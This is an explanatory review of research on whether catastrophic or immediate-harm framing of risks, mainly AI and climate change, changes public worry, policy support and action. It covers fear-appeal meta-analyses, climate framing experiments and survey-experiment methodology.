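# Catastrophic and immediate-harm framing in AI risk communication: effects on public worry and support for policy

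## Two ways of warning the public, and how their effects are measured

Risk communication means telling people about a danger and what they or their governments could do to reduce it. Those who warn the public about artificial intelligence (AI) include scientists, campaign groups, journalists, officials and the companies that build the systems, and many of them want the public to support rules on the technology. They can present the risks in two ways. Catastrophic framing focuses on the worst outcomes, such as mass death, the collapse of societies or human extinction. Immediate-harm framing focuses on harms that are happening now or that affect daily life, such as a lost job, a biased decision or damage to a child. Researchers can test which framing makes people more worried, more supportive of a policy or more likely to act. Much of the older evidence comes from research on climate change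 and COVID-19.

The best-known catastrophic message about AI is a single sentence from May 2023, which appears in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). Its signatories, including the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, asked the world to treat "the risk of extinction from AI" as a priority on the level of pandemics and nuclear war. The drafters knew they were choosing which risks to emphasize. In a preamble quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), they acknowledged that people were already discussing many "important and urgent risks from AI", but said that the most severe ones were hard to raise.

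An immediate-harm message about AI might instead describe a hiring program that rejects qualified women. For climate change, a catastrophic message might warn that heat will make whole regions unliveable and bring down civilisation, while an immediate-harm message might be a leaflet about wildfire smoke and asthma at the local school. In a pandemic, a health ministry could project millions of deaths or announce that the nearest hospital has run out of beds.

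### What changes when the framing changes

The messages in these pairs differ in content as well as tone. In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) found that when AI researchers divide their field into "near-term" and "long-term" issues, they conflate four things: how advanced the AI systems are, when the impacts arrive, how certain the impacts are and how extreme they are. Messages to the public conflate the same four things, and also differ in who is harmed and whether they offer a remedy. Extinction would kill everyone, while a biased algorithm harms a group to which the reader may or may not belong. A text on job losses can easily end with retraining schemes, whereas a text on extinction often offers no remedy.

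Severity and timing are the easiest of these to pull apart on paper:

| | Already here or close | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Severe (mass death or worse) | Someone uses AI to build a biological weapon | Humans lose control of far more advanced AI and die out |
| Limited (a person, a trade, a town) | A hiring program rejects applicants unfairly; a self-driving car hits a pedestrian | Privacy wears away as data-hungry AI spreads |

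Catastrophic messages about AI tend to come from the top right of the table and immediate-harm messages from the bottom left. The signatories of the 2023 extinction statement gave no date, though, so a reader who expects very capable AI soon may put extinction on the left. An experimenter who compares only those two corners cannot tell whether severity or timing caused any difference in effect. Separating the two also requires messages from the other corners, and material for them exists. For the top left, *Read This Terrifying One-Sentence Statement About AI's Threat to Humanity* (Bova, 2023) reports that Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, listed AI-made bioweapons among the dangers behind the statement. For the bottom right, Prunkl and Whittlestone ask how today's applications could slowly change norms about personal data.

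Readers fill in what a text leaves out, so changing a single detail can alter their beliefs about other things too. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, give the example of a survey that describes a foreign country as a democracy, which also changes respondents' beliefs about where the country is. Similarly, a respondent who reads that an AI disaster will come in 2060 may picture a stranger and more powerful machine than one who reads 2028, and may also think the disaster less likely. Most comparisons of catastrophic and immediate-harm framing therefore test several differences at once. They can show which framing did better with a given audience, but they seldom show which difference was responsible.

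### Five things a warning can change

A warning can also affect some of these measures and not others, so they need separate names. Risk perception is how likely and how severe people judge a harm to be. Worry is how concerned they say they are; someone can put the chance of an AI catastrophe at one in ten and still not worry about it. Policy support is agreement with a stated measure, such as a licensing agency for AI developers or a pause in development. Salience is how high an issue ranks among the problems people think most important. Action is what people do about the issue, such as voting on it, giving money or writing to a legislator. Experimenters often ask what people intend to do instead, which is easier but less informative.

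Question wording affects what these studies measure. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), respondents rated from 1 to 7 whether AI presents "an opportunity or a risk to human society", and separately how far they agreed that AI "requires regulation". The risk item captures only a general leaning, so a reader can't tell from an answer of 6 whether the respondent is worried, or is thinking of extinction or jobs. The regulation item is easy to agree with because it mentions no specific rule or cost, so it is a poor measure of support for a particular law.

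There is evidence that public worry and support for policy depend on different factors. *Understanding support for AI regulation* is a 2025 statistical analysis of how survey answers about AI are related. One of the strongest predictors of support for legal requirements was whether respondents thought existing regulation was adequate. Awareness of AI did not lead directly to support for policy, which depended more on trust, perceived risk and the credibility of institutions. A message could therefore convince people that AI is dangerous without changing their support for new laws, if they believe that current law already deals with the danger.

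Researchers know least about how warnings affect what people do. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a systematic review, covers 54 articles on frightening messages about vaccines. The messages generally improved attitudes and intentions, but only one article measured whether people got vaccinated. It compared tetanus flipcharts with and without a frightening element, and vaccine uptake did not differ.

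### How to read a survey experiment

Most of the evidence on framing comes from survey experiments. As EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Survey Experiments* explains, researchers using this method randomly assign survey respondents to different conditions, such as different messages. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in age, politics and prior opinion, so a difference in their answers reflects the messages plus some chance variation.

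Surveying people before and after an event gives weaker evidence than a randomized experiment, though the two can look similar. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of people at a Harvard Science Book Talk on 11 March 2026 about AI's existential risk (the risk of human extinction or permanent loss of humanity's prospects), taken before and after the talk. A change in their answers may well come from the talk. But the audience had chosen to hear about the subject, and without a randomly chosen group that heard something else, nobody can say how much of the change comes from answering the same questions twice.

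Studies usually report results as a difference between average ratings on a short scale. In a hypothetical experiment, 1,000 people read a warning about AI and another 1,000 read something unrelated. Everyone then rates two policies from 1 (strongly oppose) to 5 (strongly support). The warning has the same effect on both ratings. Among people who would otherwise have answered below 5, it raises the rating of one in five by one point.

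| | A licensing agency for AI | Safety tests before release |
|---|---|---|
| Answers 1 to 5 without the warning | 10, 15, 30, 25, 20% | 1, 3, 6, 20, 70% |
| Average without the warning | 3.30 | 4.55 |
| Average with the warning | 3.46 | 4.61 |
| Difference (95% confidence interval) | 0.16 (0.05 to 0.27) | 0.06 (−0.01 to 0.13) |

On the licensing agency, a difference of 0.16 is equivalent to 16 people in every 100 moving up one step. The share in favour (answers of 4 or 5) rose from 45 to 51 per cent, which could matter in a close vote. The same warning had no clear effect on support for safety tests, since the interval includes zero. This doesn't show that the message does not work, because 70 per cent of people had already given the highest answer and could not go higher. Such ceiling effects, where a message shows little effect because nearly everyone already agrees, are a constant problem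 in research on AI policy when the questions propose things hardly anyone opposes.

An average also doesn't show how individual answers changed. The same 0.16 would appear if eight people in 100 had moved up two steps and the rest had not moved, or if 26 had moved up one step and ten had moved down one. The last case would include a backfire, in which a message moves people in the opposite direction from the one intended, but the average alone would not reveal it.

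Studies use different answer scales, so researchers often divide the difference between groups by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely answers spread. The result is usually written as d. For the licensing agency, d is 0.16 ÷ 1.23, or about 0.13. When d is 0.3, the average person who saw the message scores higher than about 62% of those who did not.

Finer scales partly reduce ceiling effects. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* measured policy support from 0 to 100 because small effects were expected. On that scale, someone who would have chosen the top answer on a shorter scale both times can move from 85 to 90, but someone who starts at 100 still can't show an increase. A harder question (one that mentions a price, or a product that would reach the market later) often helps more than a longer scale.

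Survey experiments raise two more concerns. The first is that respondents might guess what the researchers hope to find and answer accordingly. Mummolo and Peterson, in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, tested this on more than 12,000 participants by telling some of them the purpose of the study, and the treatment effects did not change. The second concern, which is better supported, is that the effects may not carry over outside the survey. Barabas and Jerit (2010), in *Are Survey Experiments Externally Valid?*, compared three survey experiments on Medicare and immigration with real government announcements on the same topics. In the surveys, information raised knowledge and shifted attitudes. The announcements had no discernible effect on the public at large, only on people who had been exposed to the facts. A survey experiment guarantees attention that a campaigner has to win, so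 its results are better read as showing the effect a message can have once someone has taken it in.

### Three accounts of how a warning works

Researchers who expect one framing to beat the other usually reason from one of three mechanisms.

The communication scholar Kim Witte proposed the extended parallel process model in 1992 to explain why frightening messages sometimes work and sometimes fail. In this model, people who receive a warning first judge how serious the threat is and whether it could affect them. If the threat seems slight, they ignore the message. If it seems grave, they consider efficacy, meaning whether the proposed response would work and whether it can be carried out. People who judge efficacy high try to control the danger and follow the advice, while those who judge it low control their fear instead, by distancing themselves from the risk or denying it, according to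 ORAU's *Extended Parallel Processing Model (EPPM)*. Witte's *Putting the Fear Back into Fear Appeals* (1992) argues that fear itself leads people to reject a message, while perceived threat and efficacy lead them to accept it.

On this account, a catastrophic message with no remedy is the riskiest kind to send. Efficacy is also harder to convey in messages about AI policy than in health advice. Smokers can quit, but citizens who can't install safeguards at an AI company themselves would have to believe both that a law could restrain the company and that public support would help pass it.

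Another account is based on psychological distance, meaning how far away a risk feels in time, place, likelihood or the people it affects. On this account, distant risks stay abstract, so making a risk feel close should make people care about it. This favours immediate-harm framing. Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues tested the idea directly in *The As-If Machine* (2026). Participants spent about six or seven minutes writing a story about their own lives after a future misfortune, with a language model suggesting phrases. In one experiment (1,007 people), the misfortune was a 14-month wait for a specialist after cuts to science funding. In another (894 people), it was a cyberattack on satellites. Control groups read an expert-written story on the topic or wrote about something unrelated.

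Compared with reading the expert story, writing made the risk feel closer by almost the same amount in both experiments, 0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations. But policy attitudes shifted by 0.54 standard deviations on satellite security and only 0.16 on science funding, where the difference from the unrelated-writing group (0.10) was not statistically significant. Ashkinaze and colleagues suspect that opinions on science funding were more settled beforehand, because the topic had received about 30 times as much news coverage and ideology explained more of people's views on it. This explanation is plausible but untested, since they did not vary how settled opinions were. If they are right, the heavy news coverage of AI is a reason to expect that making its risks feel closer will not, by itself, shift policy attitudes as much.

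Participants' comments show that some who wrote about science funding became absorbed in their own predicament and lost sight of the policy, which is a risk with any immediate-harm message. The most common complaint about the satellite story was that it was implausible, and one person found it "a bit too doomsday to be believable", but attitudes in that experiment still changed a good deal.

The remaining account is displacement, a fall in worry about one risk caused by attention to another. It assumes that people have a "finite pool of worry", so concern about one danger leaves less for others. Critics who call talk of extinction a distraction from the real problems of AI rely on a similar idea. To test for displacement, researchers must warn people about one risk and then ask them about a different one. Many framing studies include no questions about a second risk, so they cannot detect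 displacement.

### What the research on fear appeals found

The largest body of evidence that bears on these ideas concerns fear appeals, persuasive messages that stress the harm awaiting people who do not follow a recommendation. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015), a meta-analysis, statistically combined experiments from 127 articles, with 248 separate samples and 27,372 participants. Each experiment compared people who saw a more frightening message with people who saw a milder one, a neutral one or none, and measured attitudes, intentions or behaviour. The more frightening messages had a modest but clearly positive average effect (d = 0.29, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.22 to 0.35).

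Messages had an average effect of 0.43 when they included an efficacy statement, which tells people that the recommended step works or that they can carry it out. Messages without one had a smaller but still positive average effect of 0.21. Only 21 samples allowed a comparison of high with moderate levels of fear, and they showed no difference (d = −0.05, with a wide interval from −0.34 to 0.24).

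One of their comparisons resembles the choice between catastrophic and immediate-harm framing. Some messages stressed severity, meaning how dreadful the consequences are, and others stressed susceptibility, meaning the reader's own chance of suffering them. Catastrophic framing relies on severity, while immediate-harm framing relies more on susceptibility. Messages that raised severity alone had an average effect of 0.23, those that raised susceptibility alone 0.43, and those that raised both 0.39. This is only weak evidence in favour of immediate-harm framing, because just 20 samples tested susceptibility alone and the intervals overlap. There is somewhat firmer evidence that severity-only messages improved attitudes and intentions but had no reliable effect on behaviour.

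Tannenbaum and colleagues are emphatic that they identified no circumstances in which fear appeals backfire. Their claim is about averages across types of message, behaviour and audience. The worst type they examined, messages that mention death and ask people to give up something that feeds their self-esteem, had an average effect of −0.11, too close to zero to count as harm. Some individual samples did show a backfire, including a group of 52 smokers in a 1966 study, with an effect of −1.57. *Misinformation lingers in memory* describes another case, an experiment by Nyhan and colleagues in which pictures of sick children, meant to show the danger of skipping vaccines, strengthened the false belief that vaccines cause autism. Frightening messages can therefore backfire, but most of the evidence is against expecting them to do so in general.

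*Threatening communication* (Peters, Ruiter and Kok, 2013) gives a less optimistic account. It includes only the six experiments that varied threat and efficacy independently and measured behaviour. In these, threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high (d = 0.31). The two analyses conflict less than the dispute between their supporters suggests, because Tannenbaum's team combined behaviour with attitudes and intentions, which are easier to change. Six studies are weak evidence for a general rule, but they are a reason not to assume that a frightening message without a remedy will get anyone to act.

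Only 71 of the 248 samples in the meta-analysis checked whether people felt afraid. In those 71, the messages raised fear by one standard deviation but moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour by only 0.30 standard deviations. An AI campaign that tracks only worry could therefore overestimate its other effects.

It is unclear how far these findings apply to politics. Most of the samples were university students, and the typical message asked them to do something for their own health or safety, such as use sunscreen or get vaccinated. Thirteen of the 248 samples fell under environment or society, with an average effect of 0.24. Tannenbaum and colleagues could not test whether the messenger matters, because too few studies gave enough detail about who was speaking. Judging by the titles of the 127 articles, one dealt with fear appeals in election campaigns and one measured whether people accept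 a public policy. The policy study, on anti-speeding measures, had 74 participants. The message had a large effect on the 32 women (0.73) and almost none on the 42 men (−0.05).

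## Climate: whether dire messages backfire

Climate researchers have asked whether warnings of catastrophe make people doubt climate change or oppose action on it, which is a more political question than most fear-appeal experiments addressed. Those who believe such warnings backfire often cite two small American experiments published in 2011.

In *Apocalypse Soon?*, Feinberg and Willer (2011) tried to explain why belief in global warming had stagnated or fallen in the United States and other countries while the evidence for it grew. Their explanation starts from belief in a just world, the conviction that the world is orderly and stable and that people generally get what they deserve. Climate change threatens this conviction because it will harm people who did little to cause it. People who hold the conviction strongly can protect it by "discounting evidence for global warming", as Willer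 put it in the Association for Psychological Science's *Dire Messages About Global Warming Can Backfire, Study Shows*. On this account, a more alarming message should make them more sceptical of global warming and less willing to act on it.

### The two experiments of 2011

In the first experiment, 97 undergraduates at the University of California, Berkeley, answered questions about their politics, their scepticism about global warming and how just they thought the world was. They then read a news article about global warming. Half the students read a version that ended with apocalyptic consequences, and the other half read one that ended with possible solutions, such as technology to cut carbon emissions. Students who read the hopeful ending were more open to believing in global warming and had more faith in science, the Association for Psychological Science reported. As the theory predicted,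 students with a strong belief in a just world became more sceptical after the dire ending and less sceptical after the hopeful one, while students with a weak belief did not react this way.

In their second experiment, Feinberg and Willer recruited 45 people online in 15 American cities and tried to alter how just the world seemed to them, according to Scientific American's *Why dire climate warnings boost skepticism*. Half unscrambled sentences such as "Somehow justice will always prevail", and the rest unscrambled ones such as "Often, justice will not prevail". Both groups also watched a video about the danger that global warming poses to children. Those given the just-world sentences reported more scepticism and less willingness to reduce their carbon footprint.

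Only the first experiment compares messages. In the second, the researchers varied what people believed about justice and gave everyone a warning, so it tests the explanation for a backfire but can't show that a dire message does worse than a milder one.

Even the first experiment tests the effect of dire messages less directly than its reputation suggests. Ten years later, Willer and Feinberg described both versions of the message as dire, calling one "solvable" and the other "unsolvable". On that description, both groups of students read about a grave threat, but only one read about a way out of it. The result is therefore a much stronger reason to include a remedy than to leave out the catastrophe. It also fits Witte's threat-and-efficacy model, in which a grave threat with no remedy invites denial. Because no group read a neutral article, the claim that the dire ending raised scepticism,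 rather than lowering it less than the hopeful ending did, depends on comparing the same students' answers before and after reading.

The samples are too small to support firm conclusions. With 45 people split between two groups, a difference has to reach about 0.6 standard deviations to be statistically significant, about twice the average effect in the fear-appeal meta-analysis (0.29). If the true effect were 0.29, an experiment of this size would detect it about one time in six, and the estimate would then be at least twice the true effect. Detecting it four times in five would have required about 375 people.

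The first experiment was bigger, but its main claim, that the endings affected two kinds of student differently, is harder to establish. If the 97 students divide evenly by just-world belief, each combination of belief and ending has about 24 people. The margin of error on the difference in the endings' effect between the two kinds of student is then twice the margin on a simple comparison of the two endings. Significant results from samples this small justify a larger study, but they are poor evidence of how big the effect is.

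Feinberg and Willer came to a similar view of their own work. *The Effects of Dire and Solvable Messages on Belief in Climate Change* (Willer, Abeles and colleagues, including Feinberg, 2021), a plan for new experiments, calls the original studies underpowered, meaning too small to detect plausible effects reliably, and notes that public opinion on climate change had shifted since. It proposes several replications, some repeating the original procedure and others testing the same idea in a new way, with 6,860 participants in total, about 48 times the original number. Its criticism is a reason to distrust the size of the 2011 effects, but because the plan gives no results, it leaves open whether the just-world explanation is right.

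### Frightening pictures and personal engagement

Critics of alarming messages also often cite *Fear Won't Do It* (O'Neill and Nicholson-Cole, 2009), which makes a different claim. It studied pictures and "icons" of climate change, mainly by asking people to discuss their reactions. Shocking, large-scale images of disaster caught people's attention and raised concern, but they seldom made people feel that the issue involved them personally, and they could leave people feeling helpless.

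Interviews and group discussions are good at bringing out reactions like these. A rating from 1 to 7 would miss the reaction of a viewer who finds a collapsing ice sheet impressive and then says that nothing one person does could matter. But such discussions can't establish how common the reaction is, or whether the same viewer would have supported a carbon tax more strongly without the picture. Someone who feels powerless alone may want the government to step in for that reason. The study supports the claim that frightening images can raise worry without giving people a sense that they have a part to play, but it doesn't show that the images backfire.

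### "Crisis" and "emergency"

In 2019 the Guardian announced that it would drop "climate change" for stronger terms such as "climate emergency", "crisis" or "breakdown", and many campaigners hoped that such language would move people to act. *Upping the ante?* (Feldman and Hart, 2021) tested whether it does. The study showed 2,333 people invented tweets, attributed to the Associated Press, that used "climate change", "climate crisis" or "climate emergency". The tweets covered impacts such as wildfires, action such as states' climate plans, or both.

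The choice of term had no effect on fear, hope, policy support, intended political action or the belief that people could deal with the problem together, according to results quoted in Axios' *What moves the climate communications needle* (2021). However, "climate emergency" made the news seem slightly less credible and newsworthy. If the sample divided evenly, about 778 people saw each term. The margin of error when comparing two terms would then be roughly 0.1 standard deviations, so a large effect is unlikely, though the words could still have a tiny one.

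Feldman told Grist that this may be because people have stopped noticing the stronger words. By one count, "climate emergency" was 76 times more common in 2021 than in 2018. The tweets were also short, and longer exposure might have more effect. *Climate change terminology does not influence willingness to take climate action* (Goldwert et al., 2024) later compared ten terms, including "greenhouse effect" and "global boiling", in two experiments and found that none changed what people intended to do.

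Two earlier studies suggested that dire wording could backfire. In 2013, students who read a passage about the "climate crisis" reported less concern than those who read about "climate disruption" or the other terms tested. In Taiwan in 2020, the word "crisis" put off people with conservative views. Feldman and Hart found neither effect.

All of these experiments test the effect of a label. A tweet can use the word "emergency" without describing any deaths, so the experiments provide little evidence about catastrophic framing itself. Comparing the tweets by subject is more useful. Tweets about impacts raised fear and lowered both hope and efficacy beliefs, compared with tweets about action. The threat-and-efficacy model predicts that people will turn away under those conditions.

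The loss of efficacy may not last, though. In a study that Penn State reported, Chris Skurka and colleagues showed people threatening climate headlines, with no mention of solutions, for seven days in a row. Fear peaked after a few days and then held steady, while people's belief that they could do something about climate change grew. This is only a before-and-after comparison, but it conflicts with the idea that repeated bad news wears people down.

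### Worse scenarios and support for policy

In a more direct test, Rodon, Guinjoan and Estruch-Garcia (2026, *The limits of alarm*) showed 3,019 people in Spain a graph of global temperature up to 2100, with a short text about the consequences. Each person saw one of six scenarios in April 2024. In the mildest, warming stopped at 1.5°C and extreme weather events became 15 per cent more frequent. In the worst, warming reached 4°C and extreme events became 200 per cent more frequent. Each person was then asked about two of three policies: subsidies for electric cars, subsidies for energy-saving renovations, and new renewable energy plants. They rated from 0 to 10 whether the state should fund each policy and whether they would accept higher taxes to pay for it.

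Every scenario ran to 2100, so the experiment varied the severity of the outcome but not its date. Support for state funding and for higher taxes stayed about level from the mildest scenario to the worst. A ceiling effect might explain this for renewable energy plants, which were popular to begin with, but it doesn't explain the result for taxes well, because many people answered near the middle of the scale. About 330 people rated each policy after each scenario, giving a margin of error of around 0.15 standard deviations, so the experiment could have missed a small rise or fall in support.

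A second survey, of 3,997 people in 2025, fixed the warming at 2.5°C and varied which kind of disaster the text mentioned. Mentioning torrential rain, floods or heatwaves had no clear effect on support for renewable energy plants or for taxes to fund them. Mentioning wildfires or droughts had effects in inconsistent directions, which looks more like chance than a pattern.

Rodon and colleagues acknowledge that their forecasts were abstract and that 2100 may feel too remote to move anyone. Their worst scenario is also mild for a catastrophic message. It includes a large increase in extreme weather, with damage to health and the economy, but not mass death or the end of civilisation.

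A German team came closer to that kind of warning in *Tipping points ahead?* (Formanski, Pein and colleagues, 2022). A tipping point is a threshold beyond which a small further change can transform part of the climate system. The team randomly assigned 398 people to one of four groups. One group read that the climate would change abruptly once warming passed certain thresholds, another read that it would change steadily, a third read a general warning, and the fourth read nothing. All three texts warned that the changes might exceed human civilisation's capacity to adapt.

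People who read about tipping points judged abrupt changes more likely, but they did not rate the consequences as more catastrophic or harder to control than people who read about steady change. Their efficacy beliefs were no lower either. Readers of either forecast were willing to donate more to environmental organisations than people who had read nothing. This is the opposite of a backfire, and willingness to donate is fairly close to action. The experiment did not measure views on policy, and its volunteers came largely from social media groups and mailing lists, so many of them may have cared about the climate already.

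Larger studies also found no harm from dire messages, and little benefit. *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (2024) told some of its 10,527 participants that scientists agree humans are changing the climate, and told others that scientists also agree it is a crisis. The standard message had at most a slight effect on worry (0.05 standard deviations, interval −0.01 to 0.10) and no direct effect on support for public action. The two versions had similar effects. In a 63-country study, dire messages led people to share more climate information but did not change their support for policy, as its researchers wrote in Scientific American.

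### Whether some groups react differently

Researchers have looked most often among political conservatives for a backfire that these averages might hide. Rodon and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Scharks in which frightening messages provoked reactance, a resistance to feeling pushed, among right-leaning Americans and lowered their support for climate policies, the outcome that matters most to a campaign for new laws. The Taiwanese result points the same way. However, Feldman and Hart found that liberals and conservatives responded alike to the stronger terms, and in Spain the left and the right responded alike to worse scenarios. These two results don't rule out what Scharks found, because Feldman and Hart varied only a word and climate change divides the parties less in Spain than in the United States.

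These larger studies sorted people by politics, not by belief in a just world, so they do not test the 2011 explanation directly, but they do limit how much it could matter. If a worse scenario lowered policy support by 0.4 standard deviations among the half of the public with the strongest just-world beliefs and did not affect the other half, average support would fall by 0.2 standard deviations. The first Spanish survey would probably have detected a drop of that size.

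The evidence therefore suggests that dire climate messages do not generally backfire. More often, a bleaker forecast leaves support for policy roughly unchanged. A backfire among right-leaning Americans is plausible but contested, and the 2011 experiments are too small to establish one among people who believe strongly in a just world.

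## Climate: eleven interventions tested in 63 countries

The experiments above differ in their audiences, countries and questions, and those differences may explain why one message seems to beat another. Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* by testing eleven interventions (messages and exercises) in one experiment with 59,440 people in 63 countries. One intervention was a "doom and gloom" text about the consequences of climate change. Another aimed to reduce psychological distance by showing people damage already done in their part of the world. These are close to catastrophic and immediate-harm framing, respectively, and both groups answered the same questions afterwards.

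### What people read and did

The team asked behavioural scientists to propose interventions lasting five minutes or less and chose eleven of the 36 they received. Local researchers then ran the study between July 2022 and July 2023, in the main language of each country. They recruited about four in five participants through online survey platforms and nearly all the rest through convenience samples, meaning whoever they could reach. Such samples don't reliably show what a country thinks, but they are less of a problem for comparing messages, because the researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the eleven interventions or to a control group, with about 5,000 people in each. The control group read a passage from *Great Expectations*.

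People in the doom-and-gloom group rated their feelings about climate change, including hope, fear, anger and helplessness, before and after reading an illustrated text. The text warned that anyone who worried mainly about starving polar bears, melting glaciers and rising seas was "barely scratching the surface" of the horrors that today's young adults could live to see.

The psychological-distance group read that climate change was already affecting every region, and then read two examples of recent disasters in their own region. Americans, for instance, read about the record heat wave of 2021 and about hurricanes Harvey and Irma, which killed 232 people. Participants then ticked the aspects of their lives that they thought climate change affected, from food to mental health, and learned that all of them were correct. Finally, they imagined climate change happening today and wrote a few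 sentences about what it would do to them, their families and their communities.

These two interventions don't fully separate severity from closeness. The distance exercise also mentioned deaths, and the doom-and-gloom text described some threats as "much closer at hand" than drowned cities. The interventions also differ because only the distance group had to write about their own lives, and story-writing experiments by Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest that writing may have an effect of its own. As Vlasceanu and colleagues describe them, neither intervention offered a remedy.

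### Effects on the four outcomes

Belief was the average rating, from 0 to 100, of four statements such as "Climate change is a global emergency". Policy support was average agreement, on the same scale, with nine measures. Some, such as higher taxes on fossil fuels, airlines and meat, would cost people money. Others, such as laws to keep the oceans clean, are hard to oppose. To measure sharing, the researchers showed people a post about how much giving up meat and dairy at two meals out of three could cut food-related emissions, and asked if they would share it on social media. This analysis left out the third of participants who didn't use social media.

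The last task took effort. Each page showed 60 numbers, and people had to pick out those with an even first digit and an odd second digit. For every page someone completed, up to eight, the researchers paid for one real tree. People could stop whenever they liked.

The table compares the two interventions with the one that increased policy support the most. In that intervention, people wrote a letter to a child they knew, describing what they had done and wanted to do to leave a habitable planet. The child would read it as an adult in about 2055. All effects are relative to the control group, and each range has a 94 per cent chance of containing the true effect.

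| | Doom-and-gloom text | Reducing psychological distance | Letter to a future generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief (0 to 100) | No clear change | Up 2.3 points (1.6 to 2.9), the largest gain | Up, by less |
| Policy support (0 to 100) | No clear change on average | Up, by less than the letter | Up 2.6 points (2.0 to 3.2), the largest gain |
| Willingness to share | Up 12.1% (9.8 to 14.6), the largest gain | Up, by less | Up, by less |
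| Trees planted (0 to 8) | Down | Down | Down |

Each of the three came first on one outcome, and all three reduced tree planting. A campaign that chose its message by how often people shared it would have picked the doom-and-gloom text, which had no clear effect on average support for policy. The letter did best on policy support, but it would have been a poor choice for a campaign that needed people to do something laborious.

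None of the eleven interventions increased tree planting. This is probably due in part to a ceiling effect, since 53 per cent of the control group completed all eight pages and could not have planted more. A ceiling effect can't explain why planting fell, though. In a linked study, academics predicted the American results for belief and policy support better than the general public did, but neither group accurately predicted the effects on tree planting.

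*Emotional reactions to climate change predict climate-friendly outcomes in 63 countries*, a secondary analysis of the 5,167 people who read the doom-and-gloom text, found that their anger, anxiety, depression, fear and guilt all rose. The link between emotional reactions and climate-friendly outcomes is a correlation among people who all read the same text, and those who already care about the climate probably both feel more and do more. In the experiment itself, the text raised these emotions without raising average policy support, which is fairly direct evidence that making people feel worse about a danger is not enough to make them favour laws against it. The distance group did not rate their emotions, so the study can't show which of the two interventions worried people more.

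### Why sharing rose and tree planting fell

Sharing a post takes one click, while completing eight pages of number searches to plant trees takes minutes of dull work. This difference in effort explains why a message might increase sharing without changing tree planting, but not why it would reduce tree planting.

The simplest explanation for the fall is that the interventions that reduced tree planting also took the longest, and people who sign up for a survey of about 15 minutes may run out of patience. The control group had to stay on their page of Dickens for only ten seconds, so many of them would have reached the tree task fresher than people who had just read about hurricanes and written a paragraph about their families. When Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for time spent, some of the negative effects remained, but five other interventions appeared to increase tree planting, including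 a short message about the scientific consensus.

This adjustment is weaker evidence than the main comparison. The researchers assigned the messages at random, but participants chose how long to spend on them, and slow readers may differ from fast ones in conscientiousness or interest. An experiment with a control text as long as the interventions would be a better test.

Vlasceanu and colleagues also suggest that helplessness may have reduced tree planting. Someone who has just read about the scale of the disaster may feel that planting a few trees is pointless, much as the threat-and-efficacy model predicts. This could explain the results for both the doom-and-gloom text and the distance exercise. It fits the letter less well, because people who wrote it planted fewer trees even though they had described their own efforts to protect the planet. An appeal to join fellow citizens in cutting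 emissions also reduced planting. Lost time could explain all four results, so it is the simpler explanation, though helplessness may have added to the effect of the two bleaker interventions.

A third possibility is that people who had agreed to share a post felt they had done their part. However, in all twelve groups, people willing to share planted more trees than those who weren't. This is only weak evidence against the idea, because people who care about the climate will tend to do more of both, even if sharing somewhat reduces their motivation to plant.

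The doom-and-gloom text may have increased sharing so much partly because of the post people were asked to share, which described eating less meat and dairy as "an easy way to fight" climate change. People who had just read a frightening text with no remedy were immediately offered one, and sharing the post took almost no effort. In Witte's model, a grave threat with an easy response is the combination most likely to produce action. No one has tested this explanation, but if it is right, a post with no remedy might have produced a gain smaller than 12.1 per cent.

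### Sceptics, believers and conservatives

Average belief in climate change was high, at 85.7 out of 100, so the overall results mostly describe people who already believed in it. To see how others reacted, the researchers estimated what each person's belief would have been without the intervention. They called people with an estimated score below 35 sceptics and those above 65 believers.

The distance exercise raised belief in climate change even among sceptics, whose belief had more room to rise than that of believers. It raised policy support only among people whose initial belief was about 35 to 90, so some sceptics came to believe more in climate change without wanting more done about it. The letter raised policy support at nearly every level of initial belief.

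The doom-and-gloom text appeared to lower policy support among everyone who began below 65. It also made people who mostly did not believe in climate change more willing to share the post about meat and dairy. These results are compatible because sharing a diet tip does not commit anyone to a carbon tax, but they show that it would be misleading to treat shares as a sign of political support. The drop in policy support was not visible in the average because so few people began below 65. If, for illustration, one participant in eight began below 65 and the text lowered their support by four points, the overall average would fall by only half a point, too little to distinguish from zero in this study.

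Berkebile-Weinberg, Goldwert and colleagues (2024), in *The differential impact of climate interventions along the political divide*, reanalysed the answers of 51,224 of the participants, from 60 countries, after splitting each country's participants into a more liberal and a more conservative half. Compared with the control group, the doom-and-gloom text lowered policy support among conservatives and had no significant effect among liberals. The distance exercise raised policy support among liberals only. Both interventions reduced tree planting in both halves.

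The backfire among conservatives is small and fairly uncertain. The text's effect on policy support differed between the two halves by 1.74 points on the 100-point scale (95 per cent interval 0.15 to 3.33), or about 0.09 standard deviations. The text was the only one of the eleven interventions whose effect on policy support differed significantly by ideology, but even if none of the eleven differences were real, there would be a roughly 40 per cent chance of at least one reaching significance. The result for people with low belief is in the same direction, but it isn't independent confirmation because it comes from largely the same participants. Together with the earlier American study by Scharks, these results are stronger evidence of a modest backfire among sceptical or right-leaning people than the 2011 experiments could provide, though it still needs testing on a new sample.

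Three interventions raised policy support in both halves. One was the letter to a future generation, and another described successful protests and agreements, such as the effort to restore the ozone layer. The third began by warning that temperatures could rise by up to 6.5°C by 2100, making "super hurricanes, gigantic wildfires" and extreme shortages of food and water commonplace. People then imagined themselves in 2030 and wrote to their present selves about what they should have done. This exercise differs from the doom-and-gloom text in several ways, so comparing the two can't show why it succeeded. But it shows that a message can include catastrophe and still raise policy support among conservatives, at least when it leads them to think about what they could do.

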